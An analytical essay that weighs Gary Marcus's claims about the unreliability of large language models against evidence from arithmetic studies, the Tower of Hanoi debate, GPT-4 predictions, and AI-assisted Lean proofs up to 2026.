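In *Math is hard* (2023), Marcus discussed a study whose title claimed that GPT could solve mathematical problems without a calculator. The study's model, MathGLM, was trained on 50 million arithmetic records. Its largest version got 85.16 per cent of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5.43 per cent for ChatGPT, but its accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. Marcus pointed out that a calculator would score 100 per cent without any training. He concluded that the model generalises by similarity and never learns a complete procedure for multiplication.

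Occasional slips would produce the same decline. Long multiplication of two five-digit numbers takes 25 multiplications of single digits. Suppose that a system follows the correct method but gets each of these right only 99.36 per cent of the time, and ignore the additions:

five digits: 0.9936²⁵ ≈ 0.85

ten digits: 0.9936¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53

MathGLM's scores therefore cannot show whether the model lacked a rule or applied one unreliably. With those scores, it was a poor substitute for a calculator either way, which was Marcus's practical point.

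*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) examines the internals of three language models and reports that they represent a number as a point on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. To add a and b, the models combine their helices into one for a + b and then read the answer from it. The paper calls this the "Clock" algorithm, and a dial with ten positions shows why it works. Each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. The same method works for any pair of digits, so the model does not need to have seen the sum before.

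The last-digit calculation that Anthropic traced in Claude is also fairly general. The component that handles numbers ending in 6 and 9 is active in plain sums, in tables of astronomical measurements, and in citations of academic journals, where the volume number and the journal's founding date together give the year. When the researchers replaced it with the component for 9 and 9, the last digit of the predicted year changed as it should. Memorised sums would hardly explain that. Claude's method is still a patchwork of approximate and exact methods, and unlike the school method, it isn't guaranteed to work on every sum.

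### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Apple published the best-known test of whether models can follow a rule over many steps. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player may move only one disc at a time and may never place a larger disc on a smaller one. The solution is a rule that refers to itself. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 discs on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 127 for seven and 255 for eight.

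Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to models trained to reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. The models solved small towers easily, but their accuracy collapsed at around eight discs. As the puzzles became too hard for them, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, made no difference.

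Marcus thought this confirmed the argument of *The Algebraic Mind*, which the Apple paper cites. He conceded that many people also fail with eight discs, but he found it embarrassing that a model fails at a puzzle that first-year students routinely program a computer to solve.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the test measured the ability to write out long lists of moves more than reasoning. Models sometimes stopped listing moves, saying this was to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves, nearly all the programs were correct, though the trials were few. He also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Marcus later dismissed the comment as an error-ridden joke generated by AI. Lawsen credits Claude with most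 of the writing, but the point about the river crossings was right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases from their revised paper.

The objection about length is weaker. Lawsen himself estimates that the models had room to list the moves for 12 or 13 discs. Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came after only 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. Random errors at a steady rate don't explain the collapse either. Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle in a little under 80 per cent of attempts. If it made errors at the same rate per move with eight discs, it should have succeeded about 64 per cent of the time (0.8²⁵⁵ᐟ¹²⁷ ≈ 0.64), but it hardly ever did.

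Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection. They ran ten trials for each puzzle size from three to ten discs, asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and starting each request from the current position of the discs. The model still broke down at around eight discs. Two copies of it working together did worse, and often moved discs back and forth endlessly. Yet the same model reliably solved river crossings with 100 pairs of people and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves, so the number of moves alone does not make a puzzle hard for it.

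The dispute about programs is about what counts as having a rule. Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools, because code for these puzzles is widely available online and a model could reproduce it without understanding. That worry is fair, and the program may well be pastiche. But a person who writes a correct program and then makes a mistake while working through 255 moves by hand still has the rule. The models of 2025 could state the procedure and carry it out for small towers, but failed to sustain it for taller ones. This supports Marcus's complaint that they are unreliable, but not the stronger claim that they cannot represent a general rule.

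In 2026 Marcus claimed vindication for Apple in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, which describes a Tufts University study of models that control robots. On a Hanoi task with three blocks, the best of these models succeeded 34 per cent of the time, while a neurosymbolic system, which combined a neural network with a planner that follows explicit rules, succeeded 95 per cent of the time. With four blocks, which neither had practised, the neurosymbolic system succeeded 78 per cent of the time and the robot models always failed. This is good evidence for adding a planner to a robot, but we can learn little from it about text models, which had no difficulty with three or four discs in Apple's tests.

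The text models that failed with eight discs are more than a year old. The strongest models of late 2026 can write long proofs that pass a proof checker, a program that rejects any proof with a wrong step. They can therefore produce long chains of correct steps, at least when software checks the result.

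## How the charge of unreliability fared, from GPT-4 to the models of 2026

Marcus ends his essay by saying that "it still takes a human" to know which plausible pieces belong together. That is hard to test, because he doesn't say how often a model would have to choose well to count as knowing. Later that month, in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, he made seven predictions about OpenAI's next model that come closer to being testable.

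### Seven predictions

Marcus guaranteed that GPT-4 would blow people's minds, but predicted that it would fail in the same ways as earlier models. It would make stupid, unpredictable errors and reason unreliably about medicine and the physical world. It would often hallucinate, producing fluent statements that are false or made up. Programmers would not be able to connect it reliably to a database or a virtual assistant. It would be a "turbocharged pastiche generator", not a general intelligence, and its behaviour would not reliably follow human values. He also predicted that within a decade researchers would move on from scaling, or training bigger models on more text, and would combine language models with explicit knowledge and tools for reasoning.

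GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and in Communications of the ACM Marcus called it both amazing and a failure. He had correctly predicted that it would make stupid errors and hallucinate. Microsoft's search engine Bing, which used GPT-4, still made things up even though it had current search results to work from. But these predictions were hard to get wrong, because Marcus set no threshold for "a significant number" of stupid errors, and a system with millions of users will make many errors even if its error rate is low.

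By the same loose standard, they hold for the models of 2026. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when one polynomial function can undo another. A couple of days later, in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) described asking Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that the premise wasn't quite right, because nobody had found a counterexample. Its training text presumably ended before the discovery, so the mistake came from stale knowledge rather than from joining the wrong pieces, though Mike Ma could still have asked his question about it.

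The prediction about other programs was true of GPT-4 but later stopped being true. A program that reads a model's output usually needs an exact format, with every bracket and field name in place. In August 2024 OpenAI reported that the GPT-4 of June 2023 got complicated formats right less than 40 per cent of the time, while a newer model scored 100 per cent with a feature called Structured Outputs. Before each weighted draw, ordinary code works out which pieces of text the format allows next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. This guarantees the correct format, but the contents can still be wrong.

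Marcus's claim about scaling is harder to judge. He thought GPT-4 improved on its predecessors in degree but not in kind, and in *GPT-5*, Marcus (2025) called that model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". In February 2025, between those two judgments, Todd (2025) agreed in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* that scaling would run out one day, but thought it clearly had not yet. The seventh prediction has until 2032 to come true. Developers have added tools and new kinds of training to their models, as Marcus expected, but have kept the large language model at the centre.

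### Repaired examples

Each new model correctly answers some of the questions that Marcus used against the last one. In a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander gave an advanced version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. For instance, GPT-2 had added one trophy to two and got five, while the newer model got three. The advanced version also scored four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander disputed some of the failures too. When the model continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", he thought the answer was reasonable, because Americans don't usually boast to one another about speaking fluent English.

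Marcus replied that OpenAI had fixed the examples but not their cause, the lack of a world model. Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only the questions the old model got wrong, so his count could not include any that only the new model got wrong.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that two models are equally good, each answers 60 per cent of 150 questions correctly, and which ones they get right is a matter of luck:

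old model: 90 right, 60 wrong

new model on those 60: 36 right

new model on the other 90: 36 wrong

Someone who retests only the 60 failures will report that the new model has fixed 36 of them, even though it is no better overall. In reality, luck plays a smaller part because some questions are harder than others. But when Davis reran the full set of questions that he and Marcus had put to GPT-3, he found much less improvement than Alexander had, and some backsliding.

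Alexander had already granted that a repair proves little on its own. ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, would greet a user who typed "Hello" in the middle of a long conversation as if they had just met. A programmer could easily fix that without making ELIZA any more intelligent. He was impressed instead by the run of repairs, each a year or two after the complaint. Todd made much the same case in 2025, when models trained to reason before answering could check their own work and so passed tests that earlier models had failed.

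The two sides predict different results on new questions. If a repair is local, a model that can now count trophies should still fail new counting questions at nearly the old rate, whereas if the cause of the failures has weakened, it should fail less often on counting questions in general. Alexander tried one similar question for each prompt, which was the right idea but far too small a test. A proper test would fix a large set of questions in advance, put each to both models several times, and count the losses along with the gains. Marcus instead offered to bet that, given free access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find plenty of failures within a day. They very probably would have, but two experts looking for failures can find them whether a model fails once in ten questions or once in a thousand.

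The questions must also be new to the model, because it may remember the answer to one that was in its training text. *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* (Davis and Marcus, 2025) examines how well models do at mathematics when such leakage is minimized. Unsolved problems should avoid leakage, provided they really are unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found the answers on the internet, according to *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025).

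Much of the disagreement is now about why models have improved, which even a perfect test would not show. Marcus's predictions were about a model of roughly GPT-3's design working "without external aids", so he can attribute a later system's success to whatever its makers added. Todd points out that reasoning models are still language models, with a lot of extra training by reinforcement, which strengthens whatever leads to a rewarded answer.

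### The code around Claude

In April 2026, after the source code of Claude Code had leaked, Marcus gave the credit to the additions. Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers, in which the model reads files, writes code and runs it. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus points to a file called print.ts and describes a kernel of 3,167 lines, much of it one IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He concludes that Claude Code is neurosymbolic, part network and part rules, and that it is better for that reason, not because of scaling. He calls this a "massive vindication".

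Claude Code is a neurosymbolic hybrid by his definition, but the definition is broad enough to cover almost everything, including any model that can run a calculator. A reader replied under the post that developers had wrapped rules around these models almost from the start, such as a simple text search that screened GPT-3's output for forbidden content. The program that draws each word from the model's probabilities is also ordinary code. If all of this counts, the systems Marcus criticised in 2022 were neurosymbolic too.

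The conditional does not necessarily explain the success. Claude Code has a "print" mode, which runs a request without the interactive screen, and the file's name suggests that it handles that traffic and not the writing of code. An experiment could test the explanation by putting GPT-3 inside the same 3,167 lines and the current Claude inside a much simpler loop, then comparing the programs they write. Marcus cites no such comparison, and it is hard to believe that GPT-3 would win.

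He has a better argument in the tools themselves. When Claude runs a program and gets an error message, the computer has detected a mistake that the model missed, and the model can try again. The same reader called this a filter that cleans up after "very wasteful generation", and denied that Claude Code understands what it is doing. Even if the generation is wasteful, the filter does part of the job that Marcus had reserved for people.

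### A proof in 17 million lines

Mathematics has the strictest filter of all. Lean, a proof checker introduced in 2013, works on proofs that somebody has rewritten as code. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), it spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking by hand. For a language model it does more. Suppose that a proof takes 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof without a mistake is

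0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. If Lean checks each step and the model tries again whenever Lean rejects one, it needs about 1,000 / 0.99 ≈ 1,010 attempts and ends with a correct proof. An unreliable writer with a reliable checker makes a reliable pair.

However, Lean rejects only invalid steps. It accepts the endless number of valid steps that lead nowhere, so it would not have helped the monkeys at their typewriters. A person or a model still has to propose steps that together lead to a proof.

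On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from an unreleased model. The company said a single AI agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking on ChatGPT's Pro tier. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI describes 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved, and that only 21 per cent of the results are counterexamples. The rest are mostly general proofs, which establish or refute a claim about every case.

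In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, written in a hurry before a flight, Marcus (2026) replied that the release could be a real step toward general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data. He complained that OpenAI had explained neither its procedure nor its training, and that nobody knew the failure rate. The first complaint was fair, since OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. But OpenAI had also disclosed that it tried about 4,000 problems, and the model produced reportable results on roughly 9 per cent of them.

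Lean did only part of the sorting, since just 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean certificate four days after the release. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, but the great majority still stood, and Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. Lean may have been used in the training, as Marcus suspects, but a model that gets this far from one prompt is choosing which pieces belong together without human help, at least in mathematics.

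Six weeks later Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, we would expect about 78,630 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate for numbers up to n never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

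Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but warned against giving AI all the credit. As far as he could tell, Claude could not have done it alone. An exceptional mathematician had guided the work over months, with help from Lean and from Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had already written for Lean. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's own account, which supports much of this. Alpöge had the two main ideas and chose the setting in which to combine them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof adapts an older argument that relies on something with no obvious equivalent among whole numbers. It replaces that missing piece with a long chain of constructions called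 theta lifts, and Claude suggested the chain's length.

That suggestion counts against Marcus's remark that, so far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques or concepts. It is less clear how much Alpöge mattered. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) could not say whether Alpöge's success came more from skill or from better models and more computing power, and guessed that both contributed. Claude had also tried without Alpöge. Anthropic reported in August that when Claude was asked about the hypothesis in an open-ended way, it failed to prove it but found a new related result, then recommended that a human number theorist validate its findings.

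By November, validation no longer depended on a number theorist's judgement. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, which no person could read through. Formal checking can still fail in two ways: the checker may have a bug, or the code may prove a slightly different theorem from the intended one. Aaronson notes that past bugs in Lean's core allowed proofs that 0 = 1. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), two independent checking programs accepted the whole proof, and its theorems matched the statements in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had written the hypothesis formally well before the proof, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Aaronson adds that, as of 20 November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a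 Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

### Outside mathematics

Marcus compares the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an astonishing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers everyday questions. It holds up better for Lean and Mathlib, which are of little use in medicine or business. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that methods which rely on verification would help mathematics more than other fields.

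A proof is correct if each step follows from the ones before it, and a computer can check that without knowing anything about the world. No program can work out from axioms whether a drug is safe or a contract is wise, so somebody has to run the trial or wait for the dispute. Software is the next easiest thing to check after mathematics, because a computer can run a program and see whether it passes its tests, but the tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, agrees that the methods should extend to whatever can definitely be tested. Mowshowitz reports that this alarms Yudkowsky because improving AI is one of those things.

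For everyday questions of fact, a model mostly has to decide for itself whether to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests teach it to decide badly. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, and one that admits ignorance has none, so guessing always pays. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs k points. If the model is right with probability p, a guess is worth

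p − k(1 − p)

on average, which is more than zero only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50 per cent sure, and with three points, more than 75 per cent.

OpenAI's figures from 2025 show how much a model's error rate depends on its willingness to guess. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined the remaining 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly but declined 52 per cent, so it got only 26 per cent wrong. A test that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

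This part of the problem has little to do with world models, so developers can reduce it without adding one. But gpt-5-thinking-mini had no more knowledge than its predecessor, and a model that assigns high confidence to a wrong answer will still give it, however answers are scored.
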